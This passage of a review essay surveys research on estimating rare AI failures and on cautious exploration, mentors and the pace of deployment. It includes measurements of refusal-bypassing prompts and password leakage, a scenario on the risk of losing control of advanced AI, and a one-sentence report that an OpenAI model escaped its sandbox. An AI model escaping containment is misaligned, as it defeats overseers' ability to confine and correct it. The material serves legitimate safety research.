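*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes what happens when the line bends. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer error, but the forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies.

The estimate from the fitted line is also too low, often badly, when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In the paper's example, only about one prompt in 100 million is likely to get past a chat model's refusals. A test with a million prompts will probably miss all of these, but a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not help.

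This problem also occurs in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

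They change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell by a factor of roughly eight. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14 and the typical error by a factor of roughly four. Ordinary training for better performance improved the grid forecast about as much, but the new method did better after both forecasts received a simple statistical correction.

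A model can be predictable and still dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They therefore normally block adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. With this safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

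On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training, meant to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This result is weaker than the one from the password game, but it is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect. The method can make a model's response to a known type of rare input more predictable, but the training inputs must include that type, so developers can't rely on it for types that nobody has thought to include.

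### Measuring rare outputs more cheaply

Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure rare behavior before a trial starts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When they sampled one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the requests drew a harmful answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74 percent drew at least one.

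Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make it misbehave more often, collected answers from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

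Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. One request had less than a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a paraphrase had a 19 percent chance. A developer who measures the risk of one query precisely may therefore know little about the risk of the next user's version. However, estimates from many queries predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries well, at least when all the queries came from the same collection of paraphrases.

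This technique requires access to the model's weights, which most operators don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behavior, generates variations on them, and repeats. The probability of the behavior is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so if each stage keeps the most severe tenth, three stages reach behavior that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers.

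This result is closer to what the operator needs because it relates probability to severity. However, severity here means length or repetition, and the prompts come from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

All these methods work best when the failure is a piece of text that nobody acts on. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. That applies particularly to agents that can use tools.

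### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Nobody has data good enough to estimate a tail index for AI losses. The best incident records describe severity in words or categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, analyzed in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026. It rates each one for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, on scales that only rank incidents by severity.

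An ordered scale shows that one incident was worse than another but not how many times worse, and the tail index depends on those ratios. Giudici and colleagues found the strongest concentration of severity in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. This may help in deciding which categories to examine first, but it can't establish how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases. They also note that severity information in incident databases is often noisy or missing.

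Counts of news reports are easier to obtain, and they have a heavy tail. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into some 54,000 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident roughly followed a power law. The number of reports measures attention, which is a poor stand-in for severity. A celebrity deepfake may attract hundreds of articles, while a faulty medical tool that harms many patients attracts few or none.

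News coverage is an unreliable guide even to how often incidents occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared media-reported incidents involving driverless cars with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and at most 0.2 after allowing for reporting delays.

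*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 blueprint for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident seem to be rising. It contrasts a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with the growing number of wrongful-death suits. It warns that the distribution of losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about extreme risks. The evidence is anecdotal, but under this pattern more trials would end without an incident, even if the average loss per use were rising.

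Cybersecurity offers better data on a related risk. As with AI models, many organizations depend on the same software, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each affected several organizations. It measures size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, and finds that a power law is a plausible fit. The reported exponent of 1.74 describes the density of event sizes, so the tail index is 0.74. This means that an event above a given size is only about 5.5 times as likely as an event above ten times that size.

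There are good reasons to doubt the infinite average that an index of 0.74 implies. A lognormal distribution, whose average is finite, fitted the data about as well. The index also describes the number of victims, not the cost in dollars. If the total cost grew only as the 0.6 power of the number of victims, because each victim loses less in larger events, the tail index for cost would be about 1.2, which implies a finite average.

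Extrapolating from such data is also very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. They put the cost of such an event at up to about $200 billion and conclude that insurers could bear it. That may be true of the insurance industry as a whole, but a single company responsible for the failure might not be able to bear the cost.

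Losses from attacks on cryptocurrency systems are concentrated too. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) attributes about 80 percent of the losses in its dataset to fewer than 50 incidents. These losses are concentrated whether or not they follow a power law. The paper describes them as following one, but the very low p-value it cites in support would normally count against an exact power law.

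There are also theoretical reasons to expect heavy tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that stays safe while a fluctuating quantity, such as the intensity of attacks on the system, remains below a threshold, and jumps to a harmful state once the quantity exceeds it. Whether the losses are heavy-tailed depends on the assumptions about the quantity and the jump. If the loss grows as the $k$-th power of the overshoot (the amount by which the quantity exceeds the threshold), and the overshoot has a heavy tail with index $s$, then the loss has a heavy tail with index $s/k$. If large overshoots instead become exponentially rare, the chance of a large loss eventually falls faster than any power law, so the loss is not heavy-tailed in the sense used here.

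The model describes a way heavy tails could arise, and it might help people decide what to monitor. It contains no loss data, so it can't show that real AI systems behave like this.

The evidence makes a heavy tail a reasonable working assumption, especially where many users depend on the same model, but it is far too weak to distinguish an index of 1.1 from an index of 2. In the running example, an operator who thought those two values equally likely would expect to gain 0.35 per use and would continue. If the operator assigned even a 1 percent chance to an index of 1 or below, which the cyber data do not exclude, the expected loss would be infinite unless something capped the loss from a single failure.

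## When one exploratory use can do unbounded harm

Ordinary exploration can work despite heavy-tailed losses when the average loss from a single try is finite. If the average is infinite, one careless try can do harm that outweighs the benefit of all later successes, so the learner needs another way to find out what is dangerous.

### Why standard algorithms try every option

Many bandit algorithms use an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. The algorithm scores each option by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest score. Greater uncertainty about an option therefore makes the algorithm more likely to choose it. The margin shrinks each time the algorithm tries the option and grows slowly while it tries others. An untried option has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries everything at least once.

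This is reasonable when later gains can make up for early mistakes. In the running example, a system with a tail index of 1.1 loses an average of 0.1 per use, or 100 over 1,000 exploratory uses. A system with an index of 2 gains an average of 0.8 per use, so it recovers that loss in about 125 uses. UCB algorithms also make few mistakes when rewards are well-behaved. The number of times they pick an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

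A heavy tail alone does not rule out logarithmic regret. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) proved in *Bandits with heavy tail* that regret can still grow logarithmically if the average of $|\text{reward}|^{1+\varepsilon}$ is finite for some $\varepsilon$ above 0. A Pareto tail meets this condition when its index is above $1+\varepsilon$, so an index of 1.1 is enough for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The algorithm can't rely on the ordinary average, because one enormous loss can distort it, but it can use the *median of means*, which splits the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One enormous loss then distorts only its own block's average. The algorithm also needs a wider margin for uncertainty, to allow for rare losses that the median ignores.

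The heavy tail makes learning slower. If an inferior option falls short of the best by $\Delta$ on average, the regret it causes over $n$ rounds grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta}\right)^{1/\varepsilon} \log n.$$

When the variance is finite, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and halving the gap $\Delta$ doubles this quantity. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, halving the gap multiplies it by 1,024. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid this dependence. Their proof covers cases such as a choice between two options that give a reward of 100, one once in 1,000 tries and the other once in 2,000, and otherwise give nothing. Any learner needs thousands of tries to tell the two apart.

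These algorithms also require a known limit on how heavy the tail can be. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches the theoretical minimum regret, to leading order, but only with a known bound on the average of $|\text{reward}|^{1+\varepsilon}$. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) gives one that works without this knowledge. It tries the options in turn for a preset period, compares their medians of means, and uses the best option from then on. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, its average regret per round still shrinks to zero, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the guaranteed upper bound on that average falls by only about 13 percent each time the number of rounds grows tenfold.

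Genalti and Metelli also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee that covers every $\varepsilon$ at once. However many rounds the learner has, it will fail on some tail that is close enough to having an infinite average. An operator who can't rule out a tail index just above 1 has this problem. If the index could be 1 or below, the guarantees don't apply.

### Regret can have a heavy tail of its own

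An algorithm with low average regret can also have some very bad runs. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that achieve the lowest possible average regret on standard problems with light-tailed rewards. They proved that the chance of regret above $x$ is roughly $1/x$, for $x$ up to a fixed fraction of the number of rounds $T$. A distribution with this tail, cut off at around $T$, has an average of about $\ln T$, so the average regret looks small even though a run has roughly a one in $T$ chance of going wrong almost from start to finish.

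The most likely cause of a bad run is that the best option gives poor results in its first few tries and the algorithm then rarely uses it again, which is another case of the hot stove effect. The problem gets much worse if the designer has misjudged the environment. For a UCB algorithm designed for normally distributed rewards, Fan and Glynn found that average regret can grow almost in proportion to $T$ if the best option's rewards vary more than the designer assumed.

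More exploration makes bad runs rarer. If a UCB algorithm explores twice as much, the chance of a regret above $x$ falls to roughly $1/x^2$. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) showed that every policy whose average regret grows very slowly on each fixed problem has heavy-tailed regret. It also showed that a policy can make the chance of a very bad run fall exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$ if it gives up that slow growth and aims instead for the best worst-case average regret, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Such a policy explores more at the beginning and less toward the end.

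This advice is useful when early failures do little harm, because the danger then is that the operator will give up on a good system. It would be bad advice for a system that could cause a catastrophe, because the operator knows least about it at the beginning. Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume that random variation in the rewards has a light tail, which rules out such a system.

### One careless commitment

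In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining gives a reward of 0, while committing can give an arbitrarily negative reward. Each input is a point $x$ in $n$-dimensional space. The origin represents a completely familiar input, and the distance $\lVert x \rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Committing is beneficial at the origin. The model also assumes smoothness, meaning that moving a distance $d$ changes the reward for committing by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a fixed number.

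Suppose the reward for committing is $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$, and that inputs vary so widely that their average distance from the origin is infinite. This would be the case if, for example, one input in $R$ lay farther away than $R$, for every large $R$. An agent that commits in the first round without looking at the input then has an expected regret in that round of at least

$$L \cdot \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

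Regret in later rounds can't be negative, so nothing the agent does afterwards can reduce the total. The result also holds if the agent commits only with some fixed probability, or if it first abstains for a fixed number of rounds, during which it learns nothing.

The theorem applies only to risky first uses where the average distance is infinite. If it were finite, the expected loss from one careless commitment would be finite too, and ordinary exploration could still work. The infinite loss comes from unfamiliar inputs, so an agent can avoid it entirely by checking how unfamiliar an input is before acting.

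However, checking is not always enough. Liaw and Plaut next suppose that every input lies at distance $T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Committing either always yields 1 or always yields $1 - LT$, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If it ever commits, it has a one in two chance of losing $LT - 1$, so its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$. If it never commits, it has a one in two chance of missing a gain of 1 in every round, so its expected regret is $T/2$. With 1,000 rounds and $L = 1$, the two figures are 499.5 and 500. With $L = 10$, the figure for committing is about ten times the figure for abstaining.

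In either case, regret grows in proportion to $T$ whatever learning algorithm is used. An operator faces a similar situation when deploying a system in a field where no comparable system has a track record.

### Learning where to abstain

Between these extremes, some inputs are familiar enough to explore safely. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a *trusted region* of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. The reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so a commitment inside the region can lose at most about $13.8L$, apart from random noise.

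The algorithm divides the trusted region into small cubes, or bins, and keeps a separate average reward for each. When an input arrives, it takes the average for that input's bin and adds one margin for sampling error and another for variation within the bin. If the total is below zero, committing there is almost certainly harmful on average, and the algorithm abstains in that bin from then on. Otherwise it commits and updates the average. Inside the region, the algorithm is therefore as optimistic as UCB and keeps trying until the evidence is clearly bad; it is cautious only in where it draws the region's boundary.

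With inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot P(\lVert x \rVert \ge \ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers gains that the agent misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so average regret per round shrinks to zero. If one input in $R$ lies farther away than $R$, then over a million rounds the agent abstains on about 7 percent of inputs just because they are unfamiliar.

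The bound is very weak, though. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$, so a bound larger than $T$ gives no useful assurance. If the constants in the first term are set to 1, that term falls below $T$ only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about $10^{390}$ rounds in ten dimensions. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the bound guarantees. But the inputs to a language model vary along far more than ten dimensions, so a developer can't use the theorem to estimate how long a real trial would take.

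Liaw and Plaut also ran one-dimensional simulations with up to 500,000 rounds. Their cautious algorithm did well whether committing was always good or good only near the origin, and whether inputs followed a normal or a heavy-tailed distribution. A standard UCB method did well in three of these four combinations, but failed badly when committing was good only near the origin and inputs were heavy-tailed. With normally distributed inputs it still did well, because very unfamiliar inputs hardly ever appeared. Caution therefore matters most when unfamiliar inputs do appear and committing on them can be disastrous.

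The smoothness assumption is hard to defend for language models because inputs that look alike can carry very different risks, as Angell and colleagues found with paraphrased requests. A better measure of similarity might solve this, but someone would have to find it before deployment. The agent must also know $L$ and $\sigma$ in advance. Assuming that inputs are independent is unrealistic when people deliberately search for a system's weaknesses. The safe default has to be available every time, and a self-driving car on a motorway may not always have one.

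The running example fails for a simpler reason. Its failures occur at random, whatever the input, so no familiar region is known to be safe. The algorithm can help an operator only if severe failures cluster in recognizable conditions. If they do, it supports the sensible practice of beginning with work close to what the system already does well and leaving unusual cases to the safe default. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one bin could also justify extending the trusted region around it, but their algorithm doesn't do this.

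Even here, a loss counts as irrecoverable only relative to a fixed number of rounds, $T$. The trusted region grows with $T$, so an agent that expects to operate for longer accepts larger possible losses. That is reasonable if the agent will still be operating after the loss. If a failure could bankrupt a company or kill people, the deployment needs a limit on possible losses that doesn't rise with the planned length of use.

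### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can only guess, and it can't correct a wrong guess. Any useful guarantee therefore requires assuming that the agent can recover from every error, knows something about the dangers in advance, or can get outside help.

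A safe default makes the problem milder, because an operator who abstains avoids Hell, though they also miss Heaven. It can also offset the losses from some exploration. Liaw and Plaut describe earlier methods in which the agent must keep its performance above a fixed standard and knows that its default exceeds the standard by a certain amount. If the default scores 0.1 more per round than the standard requires, and an exploratory use loses at most 100 relative to the default, the surplus from 1,000 rounds covers one such use. These methods need a limit on the loss from a single step, since no surplus can cover an unlimited loss.

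An agent that explores without any of these assumptions will probably fare badly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer program could describe. This standard is weaker than low regret, because it requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap meets the standard, since every action there is equally bad.

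Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action after a hundred attempts. One possible environment looks the same as the real one until attempt 101, after which the agent receives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience can't rule that environment out, and the agent isn't optimal there if it never makes that attempt. It must therefore make the attempt and, by the same argument, every later one. The proof assumes that the agent's real prospects never approach permanent maximum reward, since an agent that already had this could safely stop exploring.

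If each attempt at some course of action has at least a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below one in 20,000 and approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction stops being possible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally retain the power to destroy itself.

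The theorem shows that "eventually optimal, whatever the world is like" is a bad goal in a dangerous world. An operator who always insisted on one more trial before ruling out a use would be making the same mistake. The theorem concerns unlimited time, so it does not establish when disaster will occur or that a limited trial will end in one.

An agent that weighs probabilities can avoid testing an unlikely possibility forever. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is a one in two chance that the date will never come, and it values each later reward 10 percent less than the one before. Trying the second action immediately is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 also gives 0, the chance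 that the date is still to come drops to one in 103, and the agent does better to stop trying. It may miss a permanent gain, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for not testing forever.

### Asking a mentor

Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such an agent. Its payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

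The product of the chances of surviving each round is a much stricter standard than average regret. Suppose one run has 10,000 rounds with a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe in each, and another has a million rounds with a 1 in 1,000 risk in each. The average risk is lower in the longer run, but survival is practically impossible in both. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink to zero as runs get longer. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help less and less often.

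Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help at a shrinking rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. This holds even though their model lets the agent transfer lessons between similar inputs. They call this assumption *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar one.

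The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. There is then an algorithm whose total extra risk and rate of questions both shrink to zero. The condition on the mentor is plausible for a narrow job with fairly stable rules, but harder to check for a doctor's judgment across every kind of patient.

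Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world with irreversible consequences and no resets. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The new guarantee allows infinitely many situations, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. But with ten dimensions, the upper bound on average regret falls by only about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of rounds.

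An agent that relies on a mentor can eventually outperform it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to the mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. Over time it stops asking and does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with hidden permanent traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help in about 7 percent of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own. However, it has no overall guarantee of safety, because acting on a mistaken belief can still lead it to disaster.

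Asking the mentor has a major advantage over abstaining, because the system can learn from the answer. If the hospital's triage model passes an unusual patient to the nurse, the nurse's decision can help the model with similar patients later.

The theorems support this arrangement only if the model recognizes unfamiliar cases, asks before acting, and gets an answer in time. A coding agent that issues many commands a minute leaves little time for questions. Guarantees for agents that copy a mentor's actions also do not automatically cover agents that propose plans for a human to approve. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize it as dangerous. A person who would never write a certain harmful script might therefore still approve it.

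### Looking for catastrophes where they do no harm

A developer can also let a system choose catastrophic actions without carrying them out, either in a simulation or by having overseers evaluate each proposed action. If the developer is comparing several policies and treats a catastrophe as a million times as bad as an ordinary unit of reward, the square of the payoff range is about a trillion, and the number of samples a standard bandit method needs grows in proportion to that square. A sharper analysis might reduce this number, but by the rule of three, a developer who samples ordinary inputs still needs about 3 million samples without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a policy's catastrophe rate is below one in a million.

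The developer can save most of this work by guessing which inputs are dangerous, sampling from those, and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. The method also caps the penalty for a catastrophe just high enough to rule out any policy that poses an unacceptable risk. Suppose the guess assigns every dangerous input at least a tenth of its true share of the risk, rewards are at most 1, and the tolerated error is 0.1. The squared range then falls from about a trillion to 144.

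This works only if at least one policy never causes a catastrophe and the guess covers every important kind of danger that each policy poses. The simulation must also contain the system, because if the system can escape its sandbox, as OpenAI's long-running model did, its simulated catastrophes may become real.

A related method mixes such checks with live use. At each step, the algorithm chooses a policy and decides at random whether to have its action evaluated or carried out, checking more often when the estimated risk is higher. It learns only from evaluated actions and earns reward only from live ones. Over $T$ decisions, the number of checks and the regret both grow roughly as $T^{5/6}$, however severe the catastrophe. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would require about 100,000 checks. The method requires risk estimates that are never too low, though they may be too high, so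 someone must already know roughly which actions could be catastrophic. The evaluator must also be able to recognize a catastrophic action before it takes effect.

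## Reversibility and the pace of deployment

Some systems are hard to withdraw, even after a trial has shown that they are bad. A hospital that has laid off its triage nurses can't bring them back immediately when it learns that the model does worse than they did. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to remove language models after adopting them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

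In the two-state example, a good system gains 1 per period, a bad one loses 3, and the two are equally likely. If the chance $r$ of being stuck with a bad system is one third or more, a trial of any length loses on average. If $r$ is one half, each period after the first adds 1/2 for the chance that the system is good and subtracts 3/4 for the chance that it is bad and the operator can't get rid of it. A ten-period trial then loses 3.25 on average, and longer trials lose more, so the prospect of a longer future, which was the main argument for trying the system, now counts against it.

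The limit on $r$, the chance of getting stuck, falls as the possible loss rises. If a bad system loses $L$ per period, $r$ must be below $1/L$, which is one in 300 for a loss of 300 per period. Even a system that the operator can always withdraw may do irrecoverable harm first.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A developer can put off building until next year but can't restore the wilderness after building. If more information is coming, even someone who doesn't mind risk should therefore require more than a positive expected return before taking an irreversible step.

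Suppose the system in the two-state example has a 90 percent chance of being good, and research will show whether it is good after one period, whether or not anyone uses it. The operator has ten periods. If withdrawal is impossible, using the system from the start brings in 0.6 per period on average, or 6 in total. Waiting one period and then using the system only if it is good brings in $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ on average. The operator who waits gives up 0.6 in the first period but gains 2.7 over the remaining nine by knowing whether the system is good before deciding to use it.

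If the operator can always withdraw the system, immediate use is better, because the operator collects the first period's gain and can still act on the research. The total is then 8.7. Waiting is better once the chance of being unable to withdraw exceeds about 22 percent.

All this assumes that research can reveal the truth without anyone using the system. If only use could reveal it, the operator who waited a year would know no more than at the start. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes *learning by waiting*, which comes with time and research while the scale of use stays fixed, from *learning by doing*, which comes only from using or scaling a system. Economists who have modeled the pace of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about which kind of learning is available.

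### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has already switched has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. A sector that is stuck suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

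Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Write $\mu_t$ for the probability, after $t$ quiet years, that there will be a disaster, and $\lambda$ for the yearly rate at which it would arrive. The odds then fall steadily:

$$\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t} = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration starts with a 20 percent probability of a disaster, which, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the exposed sectors then get stuck, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. After 40 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 3 percent, and full adoption also takes about 40 years.

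A technology that improves faster should take longer to spread to every sector. Full adoption takes almost 60 years when the technology's growth advantage over the old one is 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.6. Damage grows with capability, so getting stuck with a faster-improving technology is worse. Delay also matters less, because more of the technology's value lies far in the future.

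However, the faster technology is delayed longer only in the more dangerous sectors. By the model's formula, the safest sectors should start using it after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one, because it becomes clearly better than the old technology sooner. The extra delay also depends on the assumption that damage exceeds benefits and rises in step with capability. If developers learned to prevent misuse as capability grew, faster adoption could be better.

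The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They assume this mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk. The assumption is reasonable for misuse that researchers can study in advance, but not for failures that occur only in use. Years without a disaster are also poor evidence about very rare ones. If there were a 20 percent chance that a technology could cause a disaster, and such a disaster would take 200 years to arrive on average, forty years without one would lower that chance only to 17 percent.

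This model also assumes that gaining knowledge takes no resources. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats knowledge as the product of safety research, which competes for computing power with paying customers and with research on stronger models. In the paper's scenario, a lab starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and, at full speed, would need 18 months to develop one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything.

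The regulator in this scenario wants to keep the monthly chance of losing control of the AI below a ceiling of about 1 percent and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, it can halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the research is only half as productive, it needs more than 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both goals.

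When research is productive enough, the lab can do safety research first and then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and can devote the rest to safety. At the lowest research productivity at which one version of this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, all of it in the first two years.

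These figures come from a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. But Gan's distinction between two sources of danger doesn't depend on the figures. Some danger accumulates each month a model is deployed, and some comes from moving to a stronger model. Slowing down without learning anything leaves the danger from each upgrade unchanged and adds months of exposure to the models already in use.

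### Learning by doing

When people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it, slower adoption also slows learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this case with two periods and an adoption level $x$ between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage $d$. The chance of discovering a harmful technology in the first period equals $x$, so full adoption is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful.

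If adoption is reversible and the future counts as much as the present, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the probability $\mu$ that the technology is harmful satisfies

$$\mu \le \frac{2b}{d+b}.$$

The paper's general formula, which includes discounting, has a minus sign where its algebra gives a plus. In the two-state example, $b$ is 1 and $d$ is 4, for a net loss of 3. The limit is 40 percent, while an operator who expected to learn nothing would stop at 25 percent. The possibility of learning therefore justifies using some systems that would otherwise not be worth using.

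If adoption is irreversible, a larger first step makes people more likely to discover any harm, but it also leaves them with more harm they can't undo. When a share $x$ of the economy adopts first, the harm comes to light with probability $x$, and learning of it helps only the remaining $1-x$. The value of learning is therefore proportional to $x(1-x)$, which is greatest when half the economy has adopted. With the same numbers and a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, the best first step is to adopt it in two thirds of the economy.

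| Source of learning | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | Increases it | Reduces it if the technology looks good; can increase it if the technology looks somewhat bad |
| Waiting | None | Reduces it if the technology looks good; none if it looks bad |

The table compares each case with one in which people learn nothing. The argument for adopting an irreversible technology that looks somewhat bad holds over a narrower range of risk than Gans suggests. By the paper's formula, some early adoption is worthwhile up to a 33 percent chance of harm, but between about 29 and 33 percent the plan has a negative expected value, so it would be better not to adopt the technology at all.

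Gans also explains why waiting may not be a good substitute for use. Laboratory studies can measure a technology's direct effects but may miss how people adjust to it. For example, generative AI might at first make exams harder to grade and demotivate students, then give them better ways to learn, and a short study would capture only the early harm.

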